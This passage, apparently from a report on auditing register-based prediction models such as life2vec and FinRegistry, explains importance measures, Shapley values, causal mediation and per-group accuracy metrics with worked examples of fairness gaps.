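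The effect of the manufacturing code in this record is compatible with the finding that the machine-operator direction generally raises the output for death. The saliency score concerns one industry token in the context of one life, while the concept score concerns a direction that may also encode sex, age and income. An auditor could conclude from this record alone that the model favours factory workers, but would conclude the opposite from the TCAV table alone.

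The formula gives a length, which can't be negative, so it can show that a token matters but not whether the token raises or lowers the risk. The chart's colours for positive and negative contributions must therefore come from a signed quantity that the formula omits.

A small change in an embedding also has no clear meaning in a person's life. The vocabulary has no token for slightly less sick leave, only other tokens such as employment. Replacing one token with another and rerunning the model would give a result that is easier to interpret, such as how the estimate would change if the record showed ordinary work that month.

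Savcisens and colleagues used TCAV because they consider saliency unreliable for judging how the model treats a concept across the population. Kim and colleagues had raised a more basic objection, citing work in which saliency maps from networks with random weights resembled those from trained networks. If the maps look much the same with or without training, they are poor evidence of what a network has learned. That work concerned images, so the same check would be worth running on life2vec.

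The team also looked at attention scores, the weights the model uses to average the tokens into the person-summary. A large weight shows that the model draws heavily on one position in the record, but it has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether the token there raises or lowers the risk. It also doesn't isolate the token, so a large weight on Maria's March 2012 income may largely reflect the sick leave beside it. After comparing attention and saliency on the same record, Savcisens and colleagues judged saliency more meaningful. They also write that inspecting attention confirmed their TCAV findings, but weights without a sign could at most confirm that the model attends to certain facts, not whether those facts raise or lower the prediction.

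### The missing test of origin

Neither table of concept scores includes origin. The June 2023 preprint listed origin, education, sex and the major occupational groups among the labels for which the team measured sensitivity. The published article mentions only occupational groups and sex among the socio-economic attributes. The team compared the model's accuracy for people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere, but this comparison can't show whether origin raises or lowers anyone's estimate.

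TCAV is well suited to filling this gap because the trait doesn't have to be a model input. life2vec has only two values for origin, but an auditor at Statistics Denmark could use the underlying register to mark people born in Poland or Syria, then train a classifier to find a direction that separates their summaries from other people's. The same test would work on a version trained without the origin token. If the classifier could still identify the group, and moving summaries in that direction still changed the predictions, this would suggest that the model was using proxies.

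Small groups would be harder to audit. The validation set has 487,812 people, so a group that makes up 0.3% of it has fewer than 1,500 members, less than half the number the team used for each trait. An auditor could work with fewer people, but the direction would be less certain and the scores would need wider margins of error.

The choice of comparison group would matter even more for foreign birth than for occupation. Foreign-born people in Denmark tend to live longer than natives, but manual work, which some of them do, raises the model's estimates of the risk of death. Comparing foreign-born people with everyone else would mix the two influences, which could cancel out and leave a score close to the random one. An auditor would need to compare people of the same sex and age in similar jobs, and also report the unmatched score, because the model's estimates for real people reflect both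 influences.

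## Other tests of how far a prediction depends on an attribute

TCAV changes a model's internal summary of a person, and that change is hard to translate into a job or an income. Auditors can instead change the input records and compare the model's predictions. Such tests can conflict and still all be correct, because an attribute can be irrelevant to a prediction in more than one sense. *Null importance* (2026) sorts fairness rules by these senses. Some rules require predictions to be statistically unrelated to origin across the population. Others require a person's score to stay the same when only the origin field is edited. A third kind requires that the score would have been the same if the person had had a different origin from the start, including any resulting changes to their job and income. A model with no origin field automatically satisfies the editing rule, but it can still break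 the other two through proxies for origin.

### Changing one input

The simplest test is to edit one field, rerun the model and compare the two estimates. Suppose an auditor replaces "barber" with "surgeon" in all of Maria's payslips, and a calibrated model's estimate of her risk of death falls from 2.0% to 1.6%. Because the rest of her record is unchanged, the new job code accounts for the drop of 0.4 percentage points. The auditor can average this difference over many people or look for those whose estimates change most.

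But the edited Maria is a surgeon who works in hairdressing and earns a barber's wage. If the auditor had started with someone on income level 1, the edit would have created a surgeon on the lowest income in Denmark. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives a similar example, a person under 16 with a driving licence. Training fits a model only to the people in its data, so its estimate for someone who could not exist is arbitrary, and some of the 0.4 points may come from that arbitrariness.

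Changing Maria's income and industry along with her job would produce a plausible record for a surgeon, but the test would no longer isolate the effect of the job code. If the auditor changes only the code, her wage and industry are still typical of a barber, so a small change in the estimate would not show that the prediction depends little on occupation. One compromise is to swap only between jobs that real people hold at the same income and in the same industry, such as barber and salon receptionist.

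Rules that link fields can also change whether a test finds a decision unfair. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a decision, and calls a set unfair if it includes a protected attribute. For example, a fraud tool might flag anyone who is both foreign-born and registered as a foreign student. If the two fields could vary freely, it would take both to guarantee a flag, so the set would include foreign birth. If every foreign student is foreign-born, student status alone guarantees a flag, so the set leaves out foreign birth even though the tool still flags only people born abroad.

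### Shuffling or removing inputs

Permutation importance changes an input for everyone at once. A program shuffles one column, so that each person receives a random other person's income, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance = average error with the column shuffled − average error with the real data

The formula needs no retraining and works for any model, but shuffling produces many records of impossible people. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who left school before they were born. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated inputs because random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks predict poorly for combinations far from their training data. Income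 and occupation are correlated, so an auditor who shuffles them separately may overstate the importance of both.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs do not predict. For income, a program would convert everyone's income to a position on a bell curve, predict that position from the person's other records, and shuffle the differences between predicted and actual positions. It would then add the shuffled differences to the predicted positions and convert the results to incomes. A surgeon would get an income plausible for a surgeon. If a bell-curve model captures how the inputs are related, the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones.

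This version measures only what income adds to the other inputs. So does leaving an input out and retraining the model, which statisticians call LOCO (leave one covariate out). For a linear model, *Feature Importance* (2023) gives the result as

LOCO = β² × E[(X − X̂)²]

where β is the weight on the input X, and X̂ is the best prediction of X from the other inputs. Suppose β is 2 and X has a variance of 1. If the other inputs tell us nothing about X, its LOCO value is 4. If they explain 90% of its variance, the value falls to 0.4, and if they reproduce it exactly, it is zero.

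If a register recorded income twice, removing either column would not make predictions worse, but removing both might make them much worse. Auditors therefore need to remove related inputs together, as Savcisens and colleagues did with life2vec's four employment fields. Auditors can also shuffle everything except one group of inputs to see how well the model predicts from that group alone. The duplicated income columns would look important in this test.

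Removing an event can also remove other information. When Liu and colleagues hid single events from LifeSentence, hiding a retirement reduced its accuracy in predicting the next event by about 30%, and hiding the end of a job reduced it by about 22%. But their program also deleted the person's income, job prestige and satisfaction scores for that year, so some of the drop may come from the missing income instead of the missing retirement.

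### Shapley values and shared credit

Removing income may cost little because occupation carries the same information, and the reverse may be true too. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit between such inputs. A program adds a person's inputs to a prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the formula for input i among N inputs as

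φ(i) = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of inputs that come before i in each order, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for manual workers and 1% for everyone else, and does not use income. Half the population are manual workers and half have low incomes, but 80% of people with low incomes are manual workers. The average prediction is 3%. The prediction for a manual worker with a low income is 5%, which leaves a difference of 2 percentage points to divide between occupation and income.

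If we learn the person's job first, the expected prediction rises from 3% to 5%, and learning their income then adds nothing. If we learn their income first, it rises to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%, and the job adds the remaining 0.8 points.

| Order | Credit to job | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|
| Job first | 2.0 | 0 |
| Income first | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value (average) | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The conditional version gives income 30% of the credit in a model that does not use it. This version can reveal proxies, because it credits any input that carries information about the prediction. The interventional version fills in each unknown input at random from the whole population. Knowing only that the income is low would leave the expected prediction at 3%, so income would get no credit and the job would get all 2 points. This correctly shows which fields the formula uses, but the random filling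 can again create unrealistic records, such as surgeons on the lowest income.

The conditional version also depends on how many fields the auditor counts. Suppose the records include a tax bracket that exactly duplicates the income category. Adding it to the calculation leaves every prediction unchanged, but the job's credit falls from 1.4 to 1.2, and income and tax bracket get 0.4 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different results, for example if only one included a near-copy of a sensitive field.

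Developers can exploit the artificial people that the interventional version creates. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of attributes that a popular Shapley program generates, so the program's explanations made the models look fair. A Shapley chart alone therefore doesn't show that an agency's model ignores origin.

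### Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts

Causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect of origin on a score from its effect through a person's job, which neither version of the Shapley value does. The researcher first draws a diagram in which an attribute A influences both the prediction and an intermediate variable M, called a mediator.

Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, applied this to models that flag suspicious bank transactions. A was the country of the sending account and M was how active the account was. Write Ŷ(a, M(a′)) for the model's decision when the country is set to a but activity stays as it would be in country a′. The effect of moving from a′ to a is then

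total effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a))] − E[Ŷ(a′, M(a′))]

direct effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a′))] − E[Ŷ(a′, M(a′))]

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(a, M(a))] − E[Ŷ(a, M(a′))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Suppose a model flags 1.0% of transactions when the sender is in country a′. If changing only the country label raises this to 1.5%, and also changing the activity to match raises it to 1.8%, the direct effect is 0.5 percentage points, the indirect effect is 0.3, and the total is 0.8.

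The study used about five million simulated transactions because real ones are confidential. The researchers inferred countries from the names of the invented banks, or from currencies where the names did not help, so the results are not evidence about real countries. They compared boosted trees (XGBoost) with two neural networks that follow payments between accounts, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA. The table shows each model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of suspicious transactions found. It also shows effects for 21 countries relative to the United States. An effect of 0.5 means 50% more flags than at the American rate.

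| Model | F1 without country and activity | F1 with them | Direct effect, lowest to highest | Median indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.53 to 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GNN-GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.79 to 5.90 | −0.14 |
| GNN-PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 to 0.46 | −0.15 |

GNN-GIN gained the most accuracy from the added data and also had the largest direct effects. The 5.90 effect is for "Saudi Arabia", where the simulation happened to label 0.45% of transactions suspicious, compared with 0.10% for the United States. The network probably learned that difference. For XGBoost, the median direct effect was close to zero, and most of the country's influence came through account activity.

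Multerer and colleagues also calculated a flip rate, the share of transactions whose label changes when the sender's country is set to the United States:

flip rate = P(Ŷ ≠ Ŷ(US, M(US)))

The flip rates were 0.15% for XGBoost, 0.21% for GNN-GIN and 0.14% for GNN-PNA. The researchers call these very small, but the models also flag few transactions. With the country set to the United States, the published flagging rates are 0.248, 0.093 and 0.035, which fit the models' precision and recall only if they are percentages. If so, GNN-PNA's flip rate is four times the share of transactions it flags. Some flips are artefacts, because the program rescales the networks' inputs after changing the country, and even a few American transactions changed label. Still, small average effects do not mean that few decisions change.

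The formulas give the right split only if the diagram is right. Multerer and colleagues had to estimate how activity would change with country, and their estimate explained 80% of the variation in activity. They acknowledge that country probably influences other inputs too, though their diagram treats those inputs as unrelated to country.

An auditor also has to decide which routes are acceptable. The researchers generally treat a direct effect as unfair and say that an effect through behaviour may be legitimate. In a mortality or benefits model, origin might similarly affect the prediction through occupation. If employers reject applicants with foreign names, some immigrants end up in worse-paid jobs, and an auditor who accepts every effect through occupation will accept the result of that discrimination.

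### Why two mortality studies rank inputs differently

Vabalas and colleagues used Shapley values to rank the 8,530 inputs to the FinRegistry model that record events over time. For about 6.5% of the test population, they measured the size of each input's effect on the predicted risk of death, whether it raised or lowered the risk, compared with the prediction for the same person with none of these records. Hospital operations and diagnoses had the largest effects, and socio-economic records had much smaller ones. Among fairly common records, the 100 most influential were 48 hospital diagnoses, 39 hospital operations, nine drug purchases and four primary care records. When they shuffled everything except one category at a time, hospital records again came first and socio-economic records last.

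Yan (2025), in *Revisiting the social determinants of health with explainable AI*, predicted deaths among people aged 50 and over in surveys from the United States, England and other European countries. The models used between 25 and 61 risk factors, grouped into seven domains. Yan trained models on all 127 possible combinations of domains and averaged the accuracy that each domain added to the combinations without it. In all three surveys, the demographic domain, which includes age and gender, and the socio-economic domain contributed most.

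The available inputs probably explain much of the difference. The surveys cover smoking, exercise and childhood hardship, but Yan's models had no hospital records, biological measurements or genetic data. If poverty shortens lives partly by causing illness, a model can predict early death from diagnoses when it has them, but otherwise has to rely on income. Savcisens and colleagues saw a similar pattern in life2vec, where removing hospital records reduced accuracy more than removing the employment fields.

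The populations and time spans also differ. The Finnish population had an average age of 44, and the model predicted death within one year, and many people who die that soon are already seriously ill. Yan predicted deaths over roughly seven to fifteen years, which gives social conditions more time to affect mortality. Vabalas and colleagues expected socio-economic records to matter more further back in a person's history, but the ranking hardly changed when they left out the last five years of records. This is some evidence against time span as the explanation, although their model still predicted death within one year.

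The measures also differ in what they capture. The Finnish ranking leaves out 90 inputs that stay constant over a life, including basic demographic facts, and it measures changes in predicted risk instead of accuracy. Rare records had higher Shapley values than common ones, which suggests the averages are taken mainly over people who have the record. If so, a rare cancer operation could outrank a benefit that slightly changes the risk of a million people. The starting point is also odd, because a 75-year-old with no health, drug or socio-economic records would hardly exist in Finland, and the researchers had excluded such people.

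Yan's measure has a different problem: about half the combinations leave out the demographic domain, and in those, wealth or income may get credit for what it reveals about a person's age. A simple model using only age and gender already predicted well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.675 in the American survey and 0.529 in the English one. Adding everything else, with a more flexible model, raised these figures to 0.698 and 0.533. So a high rank for the socio-economic domain does not mean that it adds much once age is known.

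Even within the American survey, the ranking depends on the measure. In Yan's analysis, low physical activity and a history of smoking had higher individual Shapley values than income and wealth, but the socio-economic domain as a whole did better than health behaviours.

### Low importance does not establish fairness

The FinRegistry model relies little on socio-economic records, but that does not show that it treats rich and poor alike. Vabalas and colleagues found that it ranks people with low pensions less accurately than people with high ones, and the gap remained after they retrained it without pension data. Importance measures how far an input moves predictions or improves accuracy, usually averaged over everyone, so it does not show how often the model is wrong about a particular group.

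The average can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a field for refugee status raises the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for one person in 200 and changes nothing for anyone else. Its average effect is 0.025 points. A field that changes everyone's risk by 0.1 points would look four times as important, though it barely changes anyone's score.

Two adjustments bring the measurements closer together. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) recommends calculating importance separately for each protected group, and does so for a model that predicts long-term unemployment. This could show that the model relies on past benefits much more for one group than for another. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) keeps the usual methods of shuffling an input or retraining without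 it, but measures the change in a fairness gap instead of the change in accuracy. An input could then be important for accuracy without widening the fairness gap, or the reverse. Auditors would still have to report the gap itself, since removing any single input may leave it unchanged, as removing pensions did in Finland.

### Inserting and removing events in a simulated life

Editing one field leaves the rest of a person's record unchanged, but a model that generates records can also change the later events. Cabezas and Montorsi cut a person's Italian social-security record at a chosen year, give the earlier part to their Life Sequence Transformer, and have it generate the rest, including the dates and incomes.

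To simulate motherhood, they cut off a woman's record in the year of her first maternity leave and have the model continue from there. To simulate the same woman without a child, they cut it off one year earlier, generate several futures and average those in which no maternity leave appears, rather than deleting the leave from her complete record.

Such simulations have been tested against effects that could also be estimated from real records. In Italy, people born in January retire later than those born in December. Workers who lost their jobs when a firm closed could receive a special benefit for up to 12 months if they were under 40, and for up to 24 months if they were older.

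| Effect | Real records | Simulated records |
|---|---|---|
| Later retirement of men born in January, record cut 1 year before retirement | 7.5 months | 9.1 months |
| The same, record cut 4 years before | 7.5 months | 11.0 months |
| Longer benefit for people over 40, comparing ages within 1 year of 40 | 4.2 months | 0.2 months |
| The same, comparing ages within 12 years of 40 | 8.3 months | 8.9 months |
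| Mothers' loss of earnings, first 3 years | 25.1% | 22.6% |
| Mothers' loss of earnings, first 10 years | 11.0% | 13.4% |

The model almost entirely missed the benefit rule at age 40. It learned that older workers receive the benefit for longer but smoothed over the jump, probably because fewer than 1% of the records include this benefit. The close match over the wider age range reflects the general trend with age and is not evidence that the model learned the rule. The results for mothers are better, but they cover 631 women in southern Italy with standard employment contracts. The "real" figures are also estimates, based on comparing mothers with similar women who had no maternity leave.

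A simulation can show what would have happened to someone only if the record before the cut contains everything that influences both the event and later earnings. The Italian data don't include education, a partner's income or plans to have children. Women with identical work records may differ in all three, so the simulated futures without maternity leave may describe women who differ in these ways, rather than the same woman without a child.

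The cut also has to come before the event begins to affect the record. Cabezas and Montorsi observed that mothers' earnings changed in the two years before the birth, and they ask when a woman should count as a mother in such a comparison. In the retirement results, moving the cut back by three years increased the simulated effect by almost two months.

The simulated record must also stay coherent. When the researchers generated futures beyond 2015, where their training data end, errors such as a misplaced year marker tended to appear after seven or eight years, and only 5% of the records remained well-formed for 20 years. A well-formed record can still be wrong, so the strongest check would be to simulate a change that an agency had assigned at random, such as places on an oversubscribed training course, and compare the results with the real applicants' outcomes.

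In a related exercise from Liu and colleagues, LifeSentence receives a record of a person's life up to about age 25 and one event at about 65, such as a diagnosis, and fills in the 40 years between. The results may suggest what kinds of lives typically precede the diagnosis, but not what caused it or how to avoid it. The model also generates one life at a time without reliable estimates of uncertainty, which the researchers say it would need before anyone applied it to individuals.

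An auditor could also use Cabezas and Montorsi's model to test dependence on origin by changing a person's birth area from southern Italy to abroad, generating many careers from each version of the record, and comparing the average incomes. Because the edit comes at the start of the record, it could affect every later job and payment the model generates, whereas editing a single field in a finished record leaves the rest unchanged. The difference would measure, in euros a year, how far the model's income predictions depend on birthplace, even if none of the conditions for a causal interpretation held.

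## How accurate the predictions are, and for whom

Researchers compare a model's predictions with what later happened to people to find out how often it is wrong, and about whom. Importance measures don't show this.

### A contest to predict births

PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), the contest in which boosted trees narrowly beat a transformer, is a good test of overall accuracy because the conditions were so favourable for prediction. Teams used records up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child in the next three years. Twelve teams had access to national registers on population, taxes, education, jobs, benefits and housing, and could train their models on about 4 million people. The organisers scored the models on more than a million other residents, whose outcomes they had kept secret.

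*Births are difficult to predict* gives the results mainly as F1 scores. F1 combines recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, with precision, the share of flagged people who really have the outcome:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1, and a low value for either share pulls the score down. The winning model used boosted trees and about 100 variables that the team had picked by hand. Its recall was 64% and its precision 55%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. About 15% of the residents had a child, so the results for every 1,000 people look roughly like this:

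| | Had a child | Had no child | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 79 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 771 | 825 |
| All | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

More elaborate methods did not help. A transformer similar to life2vec, pretrained on about 19 million life sequences, scored 0.57, as did a Llama language model that the team had fine-tuned on records written out as text. Llama's score is weak evidence for the text approach, because the team had inserted a boosted-tree model's prediction into each person's text and attributes most of the performance to it.

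For comparison, Sivak and colleagues fitted a simple model to age, sex, education, partnership status and existing children. Its F1 was 0.19, a third of the winner's, but this exaggerates the difference because the two models used different cut-offs. The simple model flagged only people with a predicted chance above 50%, which few people reach when 15% have the outcome, so its recall was 12%. The winning team tuned its cut-off to maximise F1. The AUC, which needs no cut-off, was 0.79 for the simple model and 0.89 for the winner. By this measure, the simple model achieved about three-quarters of the winner's improvement over chance.

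All five top models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The winner missed 36%, so more than half of the parents it missed were also missed by all four of the others. Averaging the models' predictions or pooling their variables did not improve the results, and training on more than about 100,000 people added little. Better methods or data on more people would therefore probably not help much without new kinds of information.

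Registers don't record what people want. In another part of the contest, teams used a Dutch survey that asks people whether and when they hope to have children. Sivak and colleagues tested the best register model and the best survey model on the same survey respondents. The survey model's predictions were closer to the truth, with a mean squared error of 0.09 against 0.12, although it had trained on only about 1,700 people. When the researchers removed the questions about wanting children, the survey model's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

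### How much is chance

Even a couple who want a child can't be sure of having one within three years. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much this uncertainty limits prediction by simulating a population in which births depend only on age, having a partner, wanting a child and luck. Luck determines the month of conception, whether a pregnancy ends in a birth, and whether contraception fails. They then fitted a model using everyone's age, partnership status and intentions, so its remaining errors came from luck alone.

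For the register population, this model's F1 was 0.96 assuming contraceptive failure causes 1% of births, and 0.88 assuming it causes 17%, the estimated share of unplanned births in the Netherlands. The true ceiling on accuracy is probably lower, because people in the simulation never change their minds, separate or postpone trying for a child, and the registers do not record intentions. But medical or genetic data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random, which would raise the ceiling.

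The gap between 0.59 and this ceiling means that biological luck explains only part of the errors. Suppose an employer obtained the winning model's flags and rejected flagged applicants to avoid paying for parental leave. If the applicants resembled the population, 45 of every 100 rejected applicants would not have had a child. Even with perfect knowledge of people's intentions, the employer would reject some applicants because of a wrong prediction. In the survey version of the simulation, about 9% of the people the ideal model flagged had no child, and no further fact about them could have distinguished them from the rest.

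The same errors do less harm in planning. In the table above, the 79 false flags and 54 missed parents partly cancel out, so the model predicts 175 parents where there were 150. An official planning nursery places could correct for the excess without knowing which flags were wrong.

Sivak and colleagues suggest that some people may be harder to predict than others, such as migrants, whose education is more often missing from the records. They give no figures for this. They also left out 213,849 people who no longer lived in the Netherlands at the end of 2023, so the scores don't measure how well the models would perform for people who emigrate.

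### How the base rate changes the score

The best survey model had an F1 of 0.76 and the register model 0.59, but 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of the register population. When the researchers retrained the survey model on data with the lower rate and removed some parents from its test group to match, its F1 fell to 0.63, closing most of the gap.

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. Suppose a model flags 80% of the people who have an outcome and 20% of those who don't. The table shows the results for two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in base rate.

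| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False flags | 180 | 196 |
| Precision | 31% | 7.5% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false flags and the missed people. When the base rate drops from 10% to 2%, F1 falls from 160 / (160 + 180 + 20) = 0.44 to 32 / (32 + 196 + 4) = 0.14. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which the life2vec team uses, falls by half.

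life2vec itself provides a real example. Its balanced accuracy was 0.79 for death and 0.73 for emigration, a modest difference, but its F1 was 0.44 for death and 0.13 for emigration. Tossing a coin would have scored 0.13 for death and 0.05 for emigration, which shows that emigration was the rarer outcome in the test data.

A low F1 score can reflect a real problem in a group where the outcome is rare. A person the model flags in the second group has only a 7.5% chance of having the outcome, compared with 31% in the first. But the model's error rates are the same in both groups, and an auditor who compared only F1 scores might wrongly conclude that it recognises the outcome less well in the second. Auditors therefore need to report the true and false positive rates and the base rate for each group.

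### Unequal accuracy in Finland

Vabalas and colleagues used the AUC to compare groups in the FinRegistry mortality model partly because it does not depend on the base rate. They divided people over 65 into ten groups by monthly old-age pension, with the same number of deaths in each. Of the AUCs given earlier, 0.824 is for the group with the lowest pensions, up to €246 a month, and 0.874 is for the group with the highest, from €2,463. When someone who died is paired with someone who survived, the model wrongly gives the survivor the higher risk in 17.6% of pairs in the lowest group and 12.6% in the highest, so it makes 40% more errors in the lowest group.

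Most of the gap came from people who survived the year. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the model was more likely to wrongly flag survivors with lower pensions than those with high pensions.

The AUC was also lower for unmarried people than for married people, for immigrants than for others, and for people with a mental health diagnosis than for those without one. It was considerably lower still for people who belonged to several of these groups or who also had a low pension. Auditing one attribute at a time would miss this, because the average for unmarried people, for example, would include many who had no other disadvantage.

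Part of such a gap can come from how widely ages vary within a group. A model can easily rank a 90-year-old who dies above a 66-year-old who survives. If the members of one group are closer in age, fewer pairs are this easy to rank, and the AUC falls even if the model uses everyone's records equally well. Vabalas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after matching people by age and sex. The gaps for marital status, mental health and pensions remained, but the gap for immigrants disappeared, so age and sex seem to explain why the model ranks immigrants less accurately. An agency that used the scores would still make more errors in ranking immigrants.

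Accuracy also varied by place. The AUC ranged from 0.881 to 0.964 across Finland's regional municipalities, and was 0.924 in Lapland and 0.939 in the rest of the country. Two neighbouring areas, Pohjois-Satakunta and Luoteis-Pirkanmaa, had AUCs of 0.964 and 0.890. The researchers report that this difference is highly significant, but the two areas are at or near opposite ends of the range. Among many small areas with few deaths each, some will differ widely by chance, so picking out an extreme pair makes the difference look more surprising than it is. Accuracy was slightly higher in densely populated areas, but density accounts for only about 5% of the variation (a correlation of 0.23).

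### Looking for the cause of the pension gap

The Finnish team tested four possible explanations for the pension gap:

- **Too few examples.** A model may learn less about a group in which few people die. But each pension group contained the same number of deaths.
- **Missing records.** Poorer people may have less contact with doctors. But people with low and high pensions had similar numbers of medical records, which matter most to this model's predictions.
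- **Age and sex.** The groups might differ in their make-up. But the gap remained after matching.
- **Pension as an input.** The model might use the pension itself in a way that hurts the poor. But the gap remained after the researchers retrained the model without pension data. Retraining it without geographical data likewise left the regional differences in place.

None of these tests is conclusive. Removing the pension field leaves other fields that act as proxies for it. If poorer people are sicker, their records could be worse even when they have about as many as richer people. In some countries, missing records probably matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of American studies, describes an asthma model that was less accurate for the poorest children, 41% of whom lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off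 children.

Vabalas and colleagues can only guess that people with high pensions may be more alike. If most well-off survivors have similar, fairly healthy records, someone who is about to die stands out. Poorer survivors may differ more from one another, and some look as ill as the people who die.

A simple formula shows that this could produce a gap of the right size. If scores follow a bell curve among both survivors and people who die, then

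AUC = Φ(d / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations among people who die and among survivors. With d = 1.6 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the AUC is 0.87. If the survivors' standard deviation rises to 1.4 and nothing else changes, it falls to 0.82. These numbers are invented, but the explanation also fits the finding that most of the gap came from false alarms. The researchers could test it by comparing how widely survivors' scores vary at each pension level.

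Another possible explanation, which the team does not list, is differences in causes of death. The model predicts deaths from accidents and violence less well, so the AUC for poor pensioners would be lower if such deaths are more common among them. The Finnish data include the cause of every death, so this would be easy to check.

### A baseline with smaller gaps

The researchers also built a baseline model that uses only age and sex. It showed no statistically significant differences between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and its AUC did not rise with pension level. But it was less accurate overall. The 5% of people it scored highest accounted for 49.6% of all deaths, compared with 69.5% for the full model.

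The baseline is more equal because it leaves out the information that helps the full model distinguish between people of the same age. Suppose two women of 80 both have low pensions, and one has advanced cancer. The baseline gives them the same score. Its AUC among people of the same age and sex is therefore 0.5, for the poorest as well as the richest. Vabalas and colleagues confirmed that at every age the baseline did no better than chance in such comparisons, while the full model did better. Replacing the full model with the baseline would narrow the gap mainly by reducing accuracy, including for poor pensioners.

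That might be acceptable if the scores led to penalties, since poor survivors get more false alarms from the full model. It would be hard to defend if the scores decided who got extra medical care. The baseline is also less equal than the full model in one respect, since its AUC varied more between regional municipalities, with a standard deviation of 0.027 compared with 0.016.

### life2vec and people born outside Denmark

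Savcisens and colleagues compared life2vec's accuracy across groups in a model card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses and known limits. They found similar accuracy for men and women and lower accuracy for older people. They also report "a large difference" between people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere, and suggest that it may come from the groups' unequal representation in the data, meaning the model may have had too few foreign-born people to learn from.

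This is plausible, and the team could test it by training the model on equal numbers of Danish-born and foreign-born people. If the gap stayed the same, a lack of examples would be an unlikely cause. The gap could also come from a difference in death rates, because the team measured accuracy with a corrected version of the MCC, which depends on how common deaths are in each group. Foreign-born people in Denmark tend to live longer, and their deaths abroad may go unrecorded, so their death rate in the data is probably lower. Suppose that 4% of Danish-born and 2% of foreign-born people die, and that the model flags 80% of deaths and leaves 80% of survivors unflagged in both groups. The MCC would be 0.28 for the Danish-born and 0.21 for the foreign-born, even though the model's error rates were the same.

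True and false positive rates for each group would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. Until someone calculates them, the published result is good evidence that the score differs between the two groups, but weaker evidence that the model predicts death less well for one of them.

### Newer health models on Nordic data

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues present Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project whose volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the general population. They tested it, without retraining, on data from 1.93 million residents of Denmark aged 50 to 80.

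The model's average AUC across diseases was 0.67 in Denmark, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. The small drop is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the Danish data lacked the body weight, smoking and alcohol information that the model had used in Britain. Some or all of the drop may come from these missing inputs rather than from differences between the populations.

Average accuracy over 1.93 million people cannot show how accurate the model is for Danes with low incomes or for immigrants. Shmatko and colleagues examined accuracy by ethnicity and deprivation in the British data. Danish personal identity numbers would allow a similar comparison by income and country of birth.

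Delphi-2M learned patterns in how UK Biobank collected its data, as well as patterns of illness. For diseases recorded only by hospitals, it predicts rates that are on average ten times higher for people who already have other hospital records. Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But the model may underestimate the risk for someone who is just as ill and avoids hospitals.

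A Norwegian model that predicts patients' disability after lower-back surgery consistently underestimated how much non-native speakers of Norwegian would improve, according to *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*. On a 100-point disability scale, the mean error for patients with a herniated disc was −1.9 points for non-native speakers and 1.3 for native speakers. For patients with a narrowed spinal canal, it was −4.3 and 0.3. These differences are small but go in the same direction for both conditions, so surgeons who relied on the predictions would tend to underestimate how much non-native speakers would gain from an operation.

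Comparing AUCs could miss this problem. Vabalas and colleagues argue that equal AUCs can be read as equal error rates at every cut-off, but that holds only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. Suppose the FinRegistry model added one percentage point to the predicted risk of everyone with a low pension. The ranking within that group, and so its AUC, would not change, but the model would flag every member because all their scores would exceed the cut-off of 0.0089. An audit therefore has to check calibration in each group as well as ranking.

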